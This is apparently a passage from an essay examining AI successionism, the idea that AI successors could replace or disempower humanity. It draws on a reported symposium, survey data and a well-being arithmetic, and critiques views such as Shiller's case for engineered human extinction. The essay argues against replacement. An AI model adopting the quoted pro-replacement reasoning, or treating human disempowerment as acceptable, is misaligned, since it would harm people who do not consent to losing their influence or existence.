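Panickssery would accept very gradual change in which each generation comes from the one before and endorses it. She contrasts the evolution of chimpanzees into humans with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Happy successors who share little with us are like the llamas, except that they let us live. Her main objection therefore doesn't apply to any of the four futures as long as the human branch lasts, but it would apply if the successors gradually prevented people from having children.

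One commenter replied that people also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and that he works hard to suppress his. He is right that we shouldn't automatically act on an inborn preference. But unlike the urge to hurt opponents, the wish to have human descendants can be satisfied without harming any successor, provided there is room for both humans and successors. Panickssery also doesn't say that everyone should value her family as she does. She expects people to agree that each of them should be free to prefer their own family, and that the human species should go on existing. On this reading, her view is more about people's claims than about the value of the outcome. The people whom the successors would replace don't want to be replaced, and this counts against replacing them even if the successors would be happier.

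Some people want AI to replace humans. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium in New York on creating a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that its supporters would want it to take humanity's place. The organiser, Dan Faggella, compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness, and asked whether AI might carry that flame further. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company said he was content for humans not to survive, because AI systems had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

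Vox calls the movement highly influential. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also says that such ideas have gained momentum, but it cites the Vox article for this, so it is not independent evidence. The paper distinguishes successionists who explicitly oppose human suffering and destruction from others with more extreme views, but says that even the milder ones remain open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it.

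### What surveys tell us

Attendance at one symposium reveals little about what most people think. Surveys cover related questions, such as whether anyone should build conscious AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers and members of the US public on such questions, scoring answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, the public slightly opposed developers actively trying to build AI with subjective experience (−0.35) and slightly agreed that they should never build it (0.20), though answers varied widely. There was much more agreement that developers should put safeguards in place now, with an average of 1.43.

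The public also tended to think that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, with an average of 0.76, compared with 0.29 among researchers. If the public is right, successors without subjective experience might be safer to live beside, but successors have to be conscious for their happiness to make the future better.

*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that one in five US adults in 2023 believed some AI systems were already sentient, and that 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. In SCIMEP's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2022), 64.4 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not, and 65.9 per cent agreed that it would let humanity push beyond its current limits.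 If the same people answered both questions, at least three in ten agreed with both statements.

The Heartland Institute, an advocacy group, and the polling company Rasmussen Reports asked Americans aged 18 to 39 about giving power to AI. 98.3 FM The Word's *Four in Ten Young Adults Open to AI-Controlled Government, Survey Finds* reports that 41 per cent would support giving advanced AI systems authority over government policy, and some 35 per cent favoured letting AI control the world's largest militaries to reduce war deaths. Mentioning fewer war deaths probably made people more likely to agree, and someone fed up with politicians may say yes without imagining that the change could be permanent.

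None of these questions presents people with the four futures or asks whether they would accept replacement. A better survey would have people compare a future where humans live comfortably but have no say, alongside happy AI successors, to one where both groups flourish and govern themselves. The answers would be some evidence of what people might consent to, though they would not settle how good either future is.

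### Mistakes that change the verdict

Extinction is the wrong baseline for judging a future with AI successors if people could also have had successors without losing their influence. People often use it anyway, in phrases such as "at least something of us will survive". The comparison is fair if extinction is the only alternative, which is why Panickssery makes an exception for that case.

The choice of baseline also affects how much people need to know about consciousness. Let *p* be the probability that the successors are conscious. If humans flourish alone, total well-being is 10. If they create successors and lose their influence, the expected total is 2 + 100*p*, which is higher than 10 if *p* is above 8 per cent. Someone who adds up well-being could therefore accept disempowerment for a small chance that the successors are conscious. But if humans and successors could both flourish,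 the expected total would be 10 + 100*p*, which is 8 points better than disempowerment whatever the value of *p*.

Another mistake is to infer from "humanity survives" that "these people are fine". It is easy to make because "humanity" can mean a species, a civilisation or several billion individuals. *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, an essay in Truthdig, objects that transhumanists and longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often count our posthuman descendants as part of humanity. On their definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without humanity going extinct. The essay presents this as a deliberate trick, which seems unfair to people who state their definition openly. But its warning is useful when somebody says that humanity will do well in 2200, because we can then ask whether a particular bus driver will be able to influence what happens to his town.

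People may also infer from successors' abilities that they are conscious or connected to us. The AI researcher at the New York symposium seems to have made a version of this mistake about connection, since a system trained on human writing need not carry on human intentions. A successor that writes moving poems about grief could have learned to do so without feeling grief or caring about anyone who does. The mistake is easiest to spot when someone describes what successors can do and then, without further evidence, calls them happy or calls them our children.

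Finally, someone can defend coexistence and then use the same argument to justify replacement. Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, describes a closely related move. Successionists write as if the forms of succession we are likely to get without intervening were good, but when challenged they say only that some form of succession may happen and might even be desirable. Kulveit, who was lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suspects that such views spread because they relieve the discomfort of people who build a technology they know to be dangerous. One commenter objected that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. The objection is reasonable, since a comforting belief may also be true, but the two claims differ whatever people's motives are.

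An argument for replacing humans needs extra premises. The Truthdig essay quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who argues that we should engineer our own extinction if the planet's resources could then support artificial creatures with better lives. His argument depends on the idea that humans use resources which would do more good elsewhere. In our example, the comfortable but powerless humans contribute only 2 points, so someone who adds up well-being would favour replacing them if this raised the successors' well-being from 100 to above 102. On this way of counting, the case for replacing humans gets stronger as the successors treat them worse. If the humans were flourishing, the successors would have to gain more than 10 points, but if the humans were poor and had a well-being of −5, the total would rise even if the successors gained nothing.

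Parfit's argument does not lead to this conclusion. He thought the man on Earth should not be very troubled by dying soon, because his Replica would live on, but he did not suggest that this left the attendant free to damage the man's heart.
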